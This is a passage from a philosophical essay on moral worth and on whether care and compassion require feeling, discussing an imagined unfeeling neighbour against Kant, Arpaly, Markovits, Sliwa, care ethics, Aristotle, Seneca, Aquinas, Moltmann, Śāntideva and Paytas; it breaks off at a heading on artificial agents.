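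By the standard of the fitness report, Ruth gets credit if duty would have led her to stop even without the wince. Herman thought this could still leave too much to luck. Suppose a shopkeeper wants both to be honest and to make a profit. Today honesty is profitable, though his wish to be honest would have been enough by itself. Tomorrow he could make money by cheating, and that wish may be too weak to stop him. We could require a sense of duty strong enough to overcome any temptation, but then only heroes would qualify, as with the battle citation. That also seems unfair to the shopkeeper, because cheating someone tomorrow wouldn't mean he deserved no credit for being honest today.

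Herman's own solution depends on what a person takes as her reason. Herman thinks Ruth can feel inclined to stop without acting on that feeling. If Ruth stops because it would be wrong to carry on, her action has moral worth, even if she also felt like stopping. *Kant on duty in the groundwork* contrasts this with Noa Latham's argument that we can't make sense of a person who has several motives for an action but is moved by only one of them. Latham concludes that we should take the *Groundwork* at face value and give credit only when duty is the sole motive.

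Latham's objection is serious. If Ruth winces, sees that she ought to stop and puts down the drill, all within a second, it is hard to say what would make it true that only her judgement moved her. The dispute matters much less for Owen. He doesn't wince, so Henson, Herman and Latham could all give him credit if he acts from duty. But Owen stops because the noise is hurting the man, and it isn't obvious that this counts as acting from duty.

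### The hospital visitor and the drowning wife

In 1976 the philosopher Michael Stocker described a patient who is bored and restless after a long illness. A friend comes across town to see him, and the patient thanks him warmly. The friend protests that he is only doing his duty. At first the patient takes this for modesty, but as they talk, it becomes clear that the friend means it. He came because he thought he ought to, not because he wanted to see the patient or because the patient was lonely.

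Bernard Williams raised a similar problem about a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. A philosopher might defend him by saying that morality permits a man to save his wife in situations like this. Williams replied that if the husband needs this principle to motivate him, he has "one thought too many". His wife might have hoped that he would need only the thought that she was his wife.

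The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* summarises the answer Kant's defenders give. A good person can visit a friend out of affection without thinking about duty, as long as she would give up the visit if it were wrong and would still go without the affection if she were obliged to. This makes Kant's ideal much less cold, but it may not satisfy the critics, who think that going to the hospital for the patient's sake is admirable in its own right, not just permissible.

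Michael Smith, whose account of unfelt desires would allow Owen to want things, turned this kind of complaint into a general argument in *The Moral Problem*. He imagines a good person who has always voted for one party, becomes convinced that she ought to vote for another, and soon wants to. Some philosophers would explain her new desire by saying that she wants to do whatever turns out to be right. Smith thinks this misdescribes good people, who care directly about honesty, fairness and the welfare of their friends and children. In his view, someone who cared about these things only because they were right would be making a fetish of morality.

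The patient might be disappointed that Stocker's visitor isn't fond of him, or that the visitor came for the sake of duty and not for his sake. These are different, as we can see from a volunteer who visits patients she has never met. She can't be fond of them yet, and perhaps she finds the ward depressing. But if she comes because they have nobody to talk to, few people would think that her visits lack moral worth. So Stocker's visitor seems morally disappointing because of what he cares about. His lack of fondness makes him a disappointing friend, which is a different complaint and doesn't usually apply to a neighbour.

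### Wanting to do right and wanting the pain to stop

A woman who says she wants to marry the richest man in town might want whoever is richest, in which case she would lose interest in Henry, the richest man now, if he lost his money. Or she might want Henry himself, who happens to be the richest. Similarly, a person who wants to do the right thing might want to do whatever is right, or might want the particular thing that makes an action right, which in the drilling case is relief for the man with the migraine. Philosophers call the first a concern for morality *de dicto* and the second a concern for morality *de re*.

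Stocker's visitor has only the *de dicto* concern. Smith criticizes people who have no other basic concern, and Williams's husband makes a similar mistake if he needs a principle before he can care about his wife's life. Owen's principled value is *de re* because he treats the man's welfare as a reason in itself. These objections therefore do not apply to him, even though he feels no more than the visitor does. They are objections to caring about the wrong thing, and do not settle whether someone who cares about the right thing must also feel something.

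### Huckleberry Finn

Arpaly's best-known example comes from Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck is travelling down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Like everyone around him, Huck believes that helping Jim is stealing from Jim's owner, Miss Watson. He looks for an excuse not to turn Jim in, can't find one, and decides to do what he thinks is right and turn him in. But when the chance comes, he can't do it. He concludes that he is weak and might as well stay a bad boy.

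The philosopher Jonathan Bennett thought that Huck acts from sympathy, which overcomes his conscience. Arpaly agrees that Huck would deserve no credit if he were merely squeamish, but she finds another reading more interesting. On the raft, Huck talks with Jim, who shares his language and superstitions, and even apologises to him. Without thinking it through, he comes to see Jim as a person like himself. If that is why he can't betray Jim, he is responding to the fact that makes betrayal wrong, and Arpaly thinks he deserves praise even though he is convinced that he is doing wrong.

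She also describes someone with the opposite problem, an extremist named Ron who believes that killing is not wrong in general but that killing a fellow Jew is. He would like to kill Tamara, but he doesn't, because she is Jewish and he wants to do the right thing. He does what is right because he thinks it is right, yet he deserves no praise, because Tamara's being Jewish has nothing to do with why he shouldn't kill her.

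Arpaly therefore holds that an action is praiseworthy when the agent does it for the reasons that make it right, and more praiseworthy the deeper the concern behind it. The example of Ron is hard to dispute, but Huck's story is more open to argument. *Huckleberry Finn and the Motive of Duty Thesis* (2026) defends Kant by suggesting that Huck has an implicit commitment to the principle of humanity, which forbids us to treat people merely as means. He would then be acting from duty without knowing it. This preserves Kant's verdict but brings his view much closer to Arpaly's. Since Huck sincerely believes he is doing wrong, acting from duty would not require the thought that one's action is right.

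### Markovits on matching reasons

In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Markovits (2010) argues for a similar view. According to her "Coincident Reasons Thesis", an action has moral worth when the agent's reasons for doing it coincide with the reasons that make it right. If Ruth ought to stop drilling because the man is in pain, and she stops for that reason, her action has moral worth even if she doesn't also think about duty.

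This may seem to make her action as much a matter of luck as that of the man who helps the thief. If a boy were trapped in Ruth's bathroom and she had to drill through the lock to free him, it would be wrong to stop, even though her neighbour would be in just as much pain. Someone moved only by the neighbour's pain would still stop. Markovits doesn't think that what a person would have done in other circumstances takes away credit for what they actually do. She imagines a fanatical dog lover who risks his life to rescue strangers but would have abandoned them if his dog had needed rescuing too. His priorities are odd, but he still saved the strangers for a good reason.

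Her thesis has a surprising consequence for utilitarians, who hold that the right action is the one that produces the most welfare overall. On their view, putting down the drill is right because it does more good in total than anything else Ruth could do. Hardly anyone stops drilling for that reason. If Markovits is right, a utilitarian would have to say that most ordinary kindness has very little moral worth, even when it is right. Markovits counts this against utilitarianism. A utilitarian might count it against her thesis instead, or reply that the man's pain is part of the total, so stopping because of his pain is close enough to stopping for the total good.

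Critics have also questioned whether motives and reasons can match as neatly as the thesis requires. The man's pain may make it permissible, but not obligatory, for Ruth to break a promise to finish a friend's shelves today. So a moral reason can have one strength as a justification and another as a demand. Ruth's motive has only one strength, and it isn't clear which of the two it should match.

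### The defence of wanting to do right

Paulina Sliwa thinks the emphasis on right-making reasons goes too far. She holds that an action has moral worth only if the agent is concerned to do what is right and knows that the action is right. Huck lacks this knowledge, so his action has no moral worth, whatever it shows about his character. Ron is a harder case for her, because he wants to do right and correctly believes that he shouldn't kill Tamara. But Sliwa can reply that he doesn't know this, because he inferred it from a false and vicious principle.

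Sliwa uses the boy in the bathroom to show what concern for the neighbour's pain alone lacks. Most real situations involve several conflicting moral reasons. A person who cares about each of them still has to work out which matters most, which means asking what she ought to do. If she isn't interested in the answer, she may do the right thing only because nothing more important came up.

Sliwa has also defended people who take moral advice. Suppose a woman can't decide whether to tell her frail father how ill he is. She asks a friend whose judgement she trusts and follows the advice, which is right. She may not know which consideration settled the matter, so it is hard to say that she acted for that consideration. But it would be uncharitable to call her wish to do right by her father a fetish, especially since that wish led her to ask.

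In *Trying to Act Rightly* (2018) and *Accidentally Doing the Right Thing* (2020), Johnson King defends people who try to do what is right. She argues that someone who responds to the features that make an action right, without realising that they make it right, does the right thing by accident. A cook who has never heard of veganism may deliberately make a dinner entirely out of plants, but it seems accidental that the dinner is vegan. Huck likewise protects Jim on purpose, but he isn't trying to do the right thing.

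The comparison works well for the cook, because we have no particular reason to admire him for making a vegan dinner. It is less convincing for Huck. If he protected Jim because Jim is a person, he acted on what matters and lacked only the correct name for it. Many of us would trust him further than we would trust Ron, who had the name but applied it to something else.

In a later paper, *Moral Worth: You Can't Have it Both Ways*, Arpaly argues that wanting to do what is right and caring about what makes an action right can't each be enough on its own to give the action moral worth. Her argument allows for one person to have both concerns. In *From duty for the right reasons* (2018), a woman called Michonne wants to save some villagers and also wants to do the right thing, and it is no accident that she succeeds. Whichever side is right about Huck, Michonne should get credit, because she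 has what each side requires.

The philosopher Cunningham thinks both sides have missed something, and proposes that credit depends on know-how. We don't give a beginner much credit for playing one good chord, even if she meant to play it and knew its name. Perhaps moral credit, too, goes to people who know how to respond to moral reasons and are using that skill. Owen could have this skill if the doubts about his understanding are unfounded, though he would have acquired it in an unusual way.

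### Three neighbours who stop drilling

The theories differ on the moral worth of the same act done from different motives. Owen stops drilling because the noise is hurting the man, whose welfare he is committed to treating as a reason. Suppose Ruth stops drilling on impulse because she feels sorry for him, without wondering what she ought to do. Dora stops drilling because she follows a rule to stop when a neighbour complains, and she has never asked what the rule is for.

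| | Owen's value | Dora's rule | Ruth's impulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kant, read strictly | Credit if he stops from duty | Credit if she keeps the rule from duty | No credit |
| Henson's fitness report | Credit if duty would have been enough | Credit if duty would have been enough | Credit if duty was also present and would have been enough |
| Herman | Credit if he acts on its being right | Credit if she acts on its being right | No credit |
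| Arpaly and Markovits | Credit | No credit | Credit if his pain is her reason |
| Sliwa and Johnson King | Credit if he knows it is right and is trying to do right | Credit if she knows it is right and is trying to do right | No credit |

Nobody gives Dora credit if she follows the rule only from habit or to avoid trouble. If she follows it because she wants to do right, Arpaly still gives her none, because the man's pain plays no part in her thinking. That seems harsh if Dora is a conscientious woman who learned the rule from people she had reason to trust. Sliwa can give her some credit. But Dora's conduct is fragile, because the rule gives her no reason to stop if the man is too ill to complain.

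This is also why it is unfair to treat Kant's duty as one of Dora's rules. In her later lecture *Duty and Deontology*, Herman describes duty as a principle for deliberating that is based on a value, and she questions the idea that an agent is done once she has made the right choice. Dora is done when the drill stops, but someone acting from Herman's kind of duty might also ask the man when he usually rests, as Owen would.

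Kind feelings don't automatically earn moral credit on any of these views. Whether Ruth deserves credit depends on what moved her to stop. If the man's pain struck her as a reason to stop, Arpaly and Markovits give her credit. If she stopped because his groans were unpleasant to hear, even they give her none, since earplugs would also have ended her discomfort.

Owen does well in every row of the table, though most rows require him to think of stopping as right, or at least be ready to, and to care about doing right as well as about the man. He can easily meet this condition, since a person who is committed on reflection to treating other people's welfare as a reason will usually also want to know what he ought to do when that reason conflicts with others. No row requires him to feel sorry for the man.

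### Depth of concern without warmth

Feeling could still affect how much credit someone deserves. For Arpaly, a person's credit grows with the depth of her concern, and emotion is one sign of that depth. People who care about morality tend to feel guilty when they do wrong and angry when they read about atrocities. They also notice more, for example when a joke is about to hurt someone, and it takes more to stop them from helping.

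Arpaly says, however, that surges of emotion don't make a concern deep and don't always show that it is. A thirsty person may feel a stronger desire for a drink than for her friends' welfare without caring more about the drink. Her most extreme example is Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, who complained of attacks of compassion for the regime's victims. He regarded these as weakness and easily overcame them. Arpaly imagines that one evening he is too tired to resist and lets a Jewish acquaintance leave Germany. He feels compassion and may even act for the right reason, but he deserves very little praise because the concern that moved him is so small.

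Arpaly therefore gives Kant's grieving man a great deal of credit, because his concern for others is strong enough to survive his grief. The cold man may deserve less credit than Kant thinks. If he has to force himself to help even on a good day, perhaps he is only half-hearted about it. But Arpaly warns that Kant tells us too little about him, and that people can seem cold, even to themselves, for many reasons.

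In most people, coldness towards a neighbour in pain is a bad sign, because they feel strongly about other things. Owen doesn't feel strongly about anything, including his shelves, so we can infer almost nothing from his lack of warmth about how much the man matters to him. We would have to judge by other signs. If he gives up a free weekend so that the man can sleep, and notices on Monday that the curtains are still closed, his concern is deep by these measures. On Arpaly's theory, he would then deserve more credit than a tender-hearted neighbour who starts drilling again after lunch.

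*Empathy and Its Role in Morality* includes the claim that an agent sometimes needs empathy to be most praiseworthy. Using this against Owen requires showing that the feeling adds to the action's worth beyond the deep concern it usually accompanies. Stocker's patient might think it does, since he wants company from someone who enjoys being there. But the man with the migraine asked only for quiet, and Owen gave it to him for the right reason, so it is hard to see what he could blame Owen for.

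The theories do rely on ideas that may require feeling, such as Kant's idea of respect for the moral law. Arpaly treats concern as a kind of desire and leaves open what desires are. If nobody can want anything without being able to enjoy or mind how it turns out, Owen has no such concern. Sliwa requires knowledge of what is right, and if Véliz is correct that a being without feelings can't understand what is bad about pain, Owen may not have that knowledge. Both doubts are about whether anyone could be as we have described Owen, so we have to settle them before we can apply a theory of moral worth to him.

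## Whether care and compassion must hurt

A tax inspector finds that an old woman has overpaid for six years and sends the money back, though she would never have noticed. He does it because the money is hers, so he has acted rightly and for the right reason, and he deserves credit. But we wouldn't normally say that he had been kind to her or that he cared about her. Similarly, Owen might deserve full credit for putting down his drill and still not be a kind man.

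Pandit (2021), in *On the Context of Benevolence*, surveys philosophers who criticize people who help from duty, like Stocker's hospital visitor. Lawrence Blum values compassion for the concern it expresses as well as for the good it leads people to do. Philippa Foot treats charity as a virtue of attachment as well as of action, which suggests that someone could do everything a charitable person does and still lack part of the virtue. Pandit adds that someone who helps purely from duty uses the person she helps as a means of doing her duty.

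Herman answers this last charge with an example, reported by Pandit, of someone buying a jacket. He might buy it because he is cold, because he wants to show off or because there is a sale, but in each case his aim is to get a jacket. Likewise, duty may move a woman to help her neighbour while her aim is his welfare, and then she isn't using him. The inspector wasn't aiming at the old woman's welfare, since he would have sent the money back even to a millionaire.

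Care therefore seems to require an interest in how the other person fares. Owen has that interest, if he is as we have described him. Whether care also requires pain, or at least some feeling, depends on what else it involves.

### Care as attention and care as work

Care ethics is a family of theories that start from relationships between people who depend on each other, rather than from rights or general principles. One of its founding books is *Caring* (1984) by the philosopher Nel Noddings, who thinks care begins with a kind of attention she calls "engrossment".

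Noddings imagines a teacher who loves mathematics and has a pupil who hates it. Her first thought is that she must help the poor boy to love it too. But this is her project, and he never asked for it. If she pays full attention to his experience, she finds that mathematics is bleak and frightening to him, and that he sees no reason to love it. Noddings calls the next step "motivational displacement", meaning that the teacher puts her energy into his ends instead of her own. She might ask what he wants to be able to do, and work from there. Noddings also thinks the boy has to receive the care in some way. If he never notices any change, the teacher has tried to care for him, but the caring is incomplete.

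None of this requires the teacher to suffer. She can see that a student is frightened of mathematics without becoming frightened of it herself, and she can give the same attention to a boy who is proud of a drawing. But Noddings describes the carer as taking the other person in and feeling with him, so she does want the teacher to feel something.

Noddings distinguishes natural caring, which we do because we want to, from ethical caring, which takes effort but also depends on feeling. A mother who is sick of her child's crying may have to tell herself that she must get up. Noddings thinks the mother can do this because she remembers times when she cared gladly and when others cared for her. If Owen has never felt anything, he has no such memories, and on this account he couldn't care ethically either.

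This seems less damaging to Owen than it first appears. The memories explain how a human comes to want to be caring, and someone else might come to want it in another way. The example of the pupil mostly supports the importance of paying attention to him and taking on his ends. The teacher goes wrong at first because she is thinking about what she loves. A stronger feeling wouldn't necessarily have corrected that, and it might have made her keener to convert him.

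The political theorist Joan Tronto gives an account with much less feeling in it. In *Moral Boundaries* (1993), she uses a definition that she had worked out with Berenice Fisher, on which care includes everything we do to maintain, continue and repair our world so that we can live in it as well as possible. She divides care into four phases, each with its own virtue:

| Phase | What happens | Virtue |
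|---|---|---|
| Caring about | Someone notices a need | Attentiveness |
| Taking care of | Someone accepts responsibility for meeting it | Responsibility |
| Care-giving | Someone does the work | Competence |
| Care-receiving | The person responds, and the carers find out whether it helped | Responsiveness |

In a nursing home, for instance, a cleaner may notice that an old man's water glass is always full. The manager asks a care assistant to deal with it, and the assistant works out how to hold the cup so he can drink. A week later, somebody asks him how he is getting on, and he says he hates the cup.

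Tronto prefers to call care a practice rather than mainly an emotion. If we think of it mainly as an emotion, people who feel warmly about the old can count themselves as caring while others, often badly paid women, wash and feed them. A care assistant who weeps sincerely over an old man but gives him the wrong tablets hasn't cared for him well.

No phase in the table mentions suffering or any other feeling. Owen could complete all four by noticing the closed curtains, deciding that the noise is his responsibility, putting down the drill and asking the next morning whether the quiet had helped. Tronto's definition is a good guide to what carers have to get right, but it is so broad that the tax inspector may satisfy it too, since he was repairing part of the old woman's world. To distinguish him from someone who cares about the woman, we need something like Noddings's point about taking on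 another person's ends.

### Aristotle's generous man

Aristotle would have different reservations about Owen. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he distinguishes a virtuous person from a self-controlled one. Both do the right thing, but the virtuous person wants to, while the self-controlled person wants to do something else and holds himself back. Aristotle says that nobody would call a man generous if he didn't enjoy giving, and that a man who is pained by giving would rather have the money.

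Aristotle's ideal does not include pain at what we give up to help others. Suppose two sisters each lend their brother a thousand pounds. One is glad to help. The other lends it because she should, and spends the week thinking about the holiday she won't have. On Aristotle's view, the second sister's pain counts against her, because it shows that she still wants the money more than she ought to.

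In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle defines pity as a kind of pain at someone's undeserved misfortune, when the same sort of thing might happen to us or to people close to us. He also thinks that virtue involves having feelings at the right times, about the right things and towards the right people. He would expect a good woman to grieve when her brother is ruined, but not so much that she can't help him with money.

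On this view, virtue requires feeling, and sometimes painful feeling. Owen doesn't meet that requirement, but he isn't like the second sister either. He wants his shelves, but he doesn't sit in the silence resenting his neighbour. Aristotle briefly considers a man who finds nothing pleasant. He says such a man would be far from human, and that there is no name for such people because they hardly ever occur. His theory is about what makes a human life go well, so we can't use it directly to judge anyone that unusual.

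One reason Aristotle thinks less of self-control is that struggling against temptation shows that a person's values are divided. John McDowell, a modern philosopher influenced by Aristotle, says that once a virtuous person sees what she has to do, the temptation no longer counts as a reason at all, so she doesn't weigh it against her duty. Owen could meet this standard without feeling anything if he sees no reason to go on drilling once he knows about the migraine.

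Aristotle's other reason is that a good person has the right feelings as well as the right actions. On this view, even if Owen does everything he should when his brother dies, his response is incomplete if he doesn't grieve. The claim is plausible for beings who can grieve. A being who can't grieve lacks a human excellence, but doesn't necessarily lack care.

The Kant scholar Marcia Baron uses Mr Darcy, from *Pride and Prejudice*, to illustrate the idea that someone with good principles may still need to learn the right attitudes and feelings. Dineen (2018), in *Kant, emotion and autism*, asks what we should say if Darcy couldn't learn them. She argues that an account of good character shouldn't exclude autistic people who have trouble feeling what others expect. On her reading of Kant, emotions can help us to be moral, but morality doesn't rest on them. She disagrees with Nancy Sherman,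 who thinks that emotion is part of a moral response, and that for human beings a response without it lacks something morally significant.

Dineen's question fits Owen better than it fits most autistic people, who seem to feel for others about as much as anyone does. It is a good reason not to treat one familiar emotional style as the test of good character, but it doesn't refute Aristotle, since a standard can be correct even if some people can't meet it.

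### Seneca's wise man

The Stoics disagreed with Aristotle about pity. Their ideal was a wise man whom nothing could upset, and their critics said such a man would be no use to anyone in trouble. The Roman Stoic Seneca replied in *On Clemency*, a work addressed to the young emperor Nero. He praises *clementia* but calls *misericordia* a disease of the mind. One of his translators, Levine, renders *misericordia* as "pity" and suggests that "compassion" may be a better translation of *clementia* than "clemency".

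According to Seneca, the wise man does everything that people who feel pity do. He gives a hand to the shipwrecked, takes in the exile, restores children to their mothers, frees the gladiator and even buries the criminal. He dries other people's tears without adding his own. Seneca compares pity to the weakness of eyes that water at the sight of someone else's sore eyes.

One of his arguments is that people who feel pity look at a person's misfortune and ignore its cause, so that some would let the worst criminals out of prison because of the criminals' tears. Sorrow also makes us bad at helping, since someone who is overwhelmed can't review the situation, think of a remedy or avoid making things worse. He also noticed that people who want to seem tender-hearted often throw money at the poor and shrink from touching them. The wise man gives as if from a common stock, and a withered leg doesn't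 disgust him.

The last of these observations agrees with Batson's finding that people who are mainly upset tend to leave when they can. The argument about clear thinking is sound for a surgeon during an operation, but Seneca has chosen an extreme case. Sorrow doesn't always overwhelm people. A daughter may be very sad about her father's illness and still argue effectively with the hospital, perhaps more stubbornly than a calm stranger would.

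These arguments draw on a Stoic doctrine that is much harder to accept, that poverty, illness and bereavement aren't really bad for us because only vice is. The doctrine explains why the wise man stays calm, but it leaves unclear why he takes so much trouble to help the shipwrecked. The Stoics replied that it is still reasonable to prefer health to sickness, for other people as well as for ourselves. Someone who thinks drowning is bad can't justify staying calm in the same way, though she may have other reasons to, such as wanting to swim well during a rescue.

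Seneca's ideal is care without pain, but with some feeling. He says that no school of philosophy is fuller of love for mankind than Stoicism, and that the wise man helps willingly and looks kindly on everyone in trouble. Other Stoic writings allow the wise man some "good feelings", including joy and goodwill. The wise man's face doesn't change when he hears bad news, but he isn't as blank as Owen.

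### Mercy in a God who cannot suffer

Medieval Christian theologians needed a stronger claim than Seneca's, because the Bible calls God merciful and most of them believed that nothing could make God suffer. Bauckham (1984), in *'Only the Suffering God Can help'*, traces this belief to Greek philosophy. The Greek word *pathos* meant both suffering and emotion, and both were considered passive. Someone in pain or in a rage is under the power of something outside himself. A perfect God couldn't be under the power of anything, so he could neither suffer nor feel emotion.

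Anselm of Canterbury, an eleventh-century monk, wrote in the *Proslogion* that to be compassionate is to have a heart that is wretched for the wretched. He asked where the wretched find consolation if God feels no sympathy and therefore isn't compassionate. He answered that God is compassionate in terms of our experience but not in terms of his own being, meaning that we feel the effect of compassion though God doesn't feel compassion himself.

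Anselm concedes a great deal by placing God's compassion in the benefit we feel rather than in God. A patient with pneumonia also feels the benefit of penicillin, and nobody thinks penicillin is compassionate. If God differs from a drug, it must be because of something in God, not just what we get from him.

Two centuries later, Aquinas notes in *Summa Theologiae* that the Latin word for merciful, *misericors*, suggests a sorrowful heart. A merciful man is sad about someone's misery as if it were his own, and therefore tries to dispel it. Aquinas says the sadness doesn't belong to God, but dispelling misery belongs to him above all, because he is the source of everything good. Aquinas adds that God gives good things out of goodness and not for his own use, whereas a drug has no such purpose. Budziszewski's modern commentary, *Question 21* (2024), defines mercy as the will to relieve another's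 suffering.

The same problem arises for love. In *God's Love*, the question just before the one on justice and mercy, Aquinas considers the objection that God cannot love, because love is a passion and God has no passions. He replies that love is a passion in creatures with bodies, but that there is also a love that belongs to the will, which consists in willing good to someone. This is close to what we have called a principled value, with another person's welfare as its object.

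The German theologian Jürgen Moltmann rejected this whole picture in *The Crucified God* (1972). He had been a prisoner of war, and he was trying to write theology that took account of Auschwitz. In a passage that Bauckham quotes, Moltmann says that a God who can't suffer is poorer than any man, because suffering and injustice don't affect him and he has no tears to weep. He concludes that "the one who cannot suffer cannot love either". The argument seems to be this:

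1. Someone who loves another person is affected by what happens to that person.
2. A being that cannot suffer cannot be affected by anything.
3. So a being that cannot suffer cannot love.

The God of the Greek philosophers fits the second premise, since on their view nothing outside him could change him in any way. Owen doesn't fit it, because if the man next door faints, that affects what Owen attends to, wants and does that afternoon without hurting Owen. Moltmann's argument therefore works only if "affected" means "hurt", but then the first premise means that whoever loves must be able to be hurt, which is nearly the conclusion.

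The first premise is still attractive on this reading. Bauckham quotes the Welsh theologian Maldwyn Hughes, who thought it a misuse of words to call God a loving father if he could watch his children go wrong without grief. If a father felt nothing when his daughter went to prison, most of us would doubt that he loved her. But we would doubt it because he is a human being who presumably minds other things, and Hughes is asking about God. We also expect grief from him because he is her father. We don't expect a neighbour to be heartbroken, though he may be very kind to her when she comes home.

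Moltmann makes a further point that is harder for Owen to answer. He says that the early theologians saw only two possibilities, being unable to suffer and having to suffer against one's will, and overlooked a third, in which someone voluntarily lets another person affect him deeply. A friend who sits by a deathbed knowing it will hurt her, when she could have kept her distance, gives something that Owen can't, because he gives up only his time by sitting there.

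Her care isn't necessarily better in every way. Bauckham says most modern critics of the old doctrine still see some truth in it. A love that doesn't depend on its own needs, and that pain can't deflect, is worth having. The Catholic theologian Karl Rahner objected to theology like Moltmann's, saying it didn't help him out of his own mess if God was in the same one.

If the God of Anselm and Aquinas makes sense, he is an example of care without any emotion. But he isn't much of a precedent for Owen, because Aquinas's God knows everything, so he doesn't need to learn what is bad about a migraine, and Aquinas thought him perfectly happy.

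### Suffering that belongs to nobody

The Indian Buddhist writer Śāntideva lived, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, between the late seventh and the mid-eighth century. His long poem, the *Bodhicaryāvatāra*, is a guide for people who want to become awakened for the sake of all beings. In its eighth chapter there is a short argument that we should remove suffering whoever has it. In the translation quoted by Harris (2011), in *Does Anātman Rationally Entail Altruism?*, the verse says of all sufferings that "they should be warded off simply because they are suffering". The argument runs roughly as follows:

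1. A person is a series of mental states and a collection of parts, with no self over and above them.
2. So no suffering has an owner.
3. So I can't give priority to a suffering on the ground that it is mine.
4. Everyone agrees that suffering should be prevented.
5. So we should prevent all of it, and not only our own.

An opponent can object that a hand protects a foot because both belong to one body, while two people have no such connection. The Tibetan commentators collected in Tsadra's *Bodhicaryāvatāra · Verse 8.102* answer that a body is itself only a collection of parts. One of them compares the body to a line of ants, which we can talk about even though nothing is there except the ants.

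The verses about ownerless suffering may not be Śāntideva's own. Garfield, Jenkins and Priest (2014) point out that an anonymous editor greatly expanded an earlier version of the poem and seems to have added these verses. This affects how we should read the poem, but not whether the argument is any good.

The obvious objection is that suffering without an owner makes no sense. A toothache is always somebody's, and if nobody has it, there is nothing to relieve. As Harris explains, Buddhists usually accept that persons exist in an everyday sense, as useful ways of talking. Paul Williams, who has developed the objection in detail, argues that if the argument is compatible with such everyday persons, he can still tell himself apart from a man called Archibald and put himself first. If it rules out even everyday persons, he argues, nobody is left to help or be helped.

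Harris thinks Śāntideva's argument can allow that persons exist in the everyday sense. Following Barbara Clayton, he compares it to an argument against discrimination. A man who wants to put his own future toothache ahead of someone else's has to name a difference between them that matters, and a distinction that is only a way of talking doesn't seem important enough to justify the preference.

However, Harris doesn't think this rescues the argument. If a way of talking gives a man reason to worry about his own toothache next year, it may also justify putting himself first. If it doesn't, he has no obvious reason to worry about anyone's toothache next year, including his own. Śāntideva replies that everyone agrees suffering should be prevented. But people may agree only because they believe in lasting selves, and they might stop agreeing if they accepted the first premise. Harris suggests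 that Śāntideva may have meant the verses as a meditation exercise rather than a proof. Harris (2018) later applies to Śāntideva the philosopher Susan Wolf's objection to Derek Parfit, that a theory of what persons are doesn't determine how we should treat them. He thinks Buddhist claims about impermanence and suffering can answer it.

Nagel reached a similar conclusion without denying that there are selves, so someone who rejects the first premise can still accept the argument's conclusion. The reason for helping does not include the helper's feelings, so Owen could act on it. The fourth premise is harder for him to accept, since other people agree that suffering is bad partly because they have suffered, and he would have to take their word for it.

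Compassion can still hurt, according to the poem. Another verse says that if one suffering can put an end to many, those with love should bring it about, even in themselves. A commentary in Tsadra's collection illustrates this with a bodhisattva called Supushpa Chandra, who went to a town to relieve the suffering of many others, although he knew that the king there would kill him. He accepted suffering in order to help, but he would have been just as compassionate if the king had spared him.

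### Kant on sharing other people's pain

Kant's longest discussion of sympathy is in the *Doctrine of Virtue*, the second part of his *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). In section 34, he considers a friend whose trouble he can do nothing about. If he lets himself catch the friend's pain through his imagination, two people suffer instead of one, and Kant says there can't be a duty to increase the evil in the world. He admires the Stoic sage who wanted a friend he could stand by, but who said "What is it to me?" when he couldn't save that friend.

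Yet in section 35, Kant says that we have an indirect duty to cultivate our compassionate feelings, and to visit sickrooms and debtors' prisons instead of avoiding them. He wants us to use our sympathy as a means to active kindness, not to share pain for its own sake. We can therefore have a duty to cultivate sympathy without having a duty to share pain, even though these visits will probably make us sadder.

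This leaves the question of what sympathy does that duty can't. *Rational Beings with Emotional Needs* (Paytas, 2015) compares three answers. The most natural is that sympathy gets us to help when duty fails to. Kant says elsewhere that nature gave us compassion to stand in for reason until reason is strong enough. Baron objects that someone who goes looking for extra motives has stopped treating duty as a sufficient one. Paytas replies that such a person may only be admitting that she isn't perfect. He is more bothered that, on this answer, people need less sympathy as they become better.

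A second answer is that we learn through sympathy who needs help and what kind. Paytas doubts this, because we usually have to notice that someone is in pain before we can feel sympathy for him. We also can't tell from feeling bad about a friend's divorce whether he wants advice, a drink or a spare room.

Paytas's own answer is that people need sympathy. He asks us to imagine a woman whose husband has died in an accident. A neighbour who feels no sorrow brings her a hot meal and his condolences because he thinks he ought to. She can tell that he isn't sad, but she is grateful, and may even respect him for coming. Paytas thinks that if everyone who visited her were like this, she would stay desperately lonely, and that no number of cold philanthropists could console her. He suggests that this is why Kant calls the duty of sympathy the duty of humanity. We have it only because human beings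 are animals who need company in their grief, so it isn't a duty that all rational beings owe to each other.

This reading of Kant is open to doubt. Kant says in the *Groundwork* that we often need other people's love and sympathy. But he remarks that sympathy can do what the thought of duty alone might not, which suggests that he was worried about weak motives. Paytas is probably closer to the truth about grief than about Kant. He also explains why Owen breaks no duty here. The duty to use sympathy is conditional, and Paytas takes this to mean that it applies only to people who have some sympathy.

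### What the person in trouble may want

The case for care without pain is strong. Seneca's wise man seems possible, at least in a milder form, and the women who practised compassion before watching films of suffering became somewhat like him. But he and the women still feel goodwill. The support for care without any feeling consists only of definitions, an argument and an account of God, none of which describes a person who managed it. Tronto leaves feeling out of her phases of care, but she doesn't explain how someone without any would notice the full glass. Still, the carer's pain isn't the purpose of care in any account we have looked at, and Owen's neighbour doesn't seem to have lost anything because Owen didn't hurt.

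The widow's case is harder because she may need more than practical help. Owen could bring her food and ring the bank, but she may also need not to be alone with what has happened, which isn't quite the same as wanting her visitors to suffer. Aristotle noticed this difference in his discussion of friendship. He says that friends who grieve with us make our grief lighter, but he isn't sure whether they take some of the weight or whether we are comforted by their pleasant company and the thought that they grieve with us. He adds that it is painful to see a friend hurt by our troubles, and that people often try to spare their friends that pain.

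The widow can also reasonably want different things from different visitors. If her sister were cheerful, the widow might wonder whether her sister had ever liked the husband. If her doctor broke down, the widow would have to look after the doctor. The man upstairs barely knew her husband, and she might only want him to do some shopping for her and not play music after ten.

Paytas offers no study to support his claim about the army of cold philanthropists, though it is easy to believe. But his helpers come out of duty, and the widow may be lonely because none of them comes for her sake. An army of Owens would come because they wanted her to be all right. They would remember that she can't face the evenings, and would let her tell the same story about the accident for the tenth time. Nobody has ever had such visitors, so we don't know whether she would find them much more consoling or eerie.

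If Owen told her he was heartbroken, she could fairly complain, because it would be a lie and grieving people rely on others to be truthful about such things. If he says he will come on Thursday because he doesn't want her to eat alone, and then comes, she has no reason to reproach him, though she will probably still want her sister's company at the weekend.

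## Guilt, blame and artificial agents

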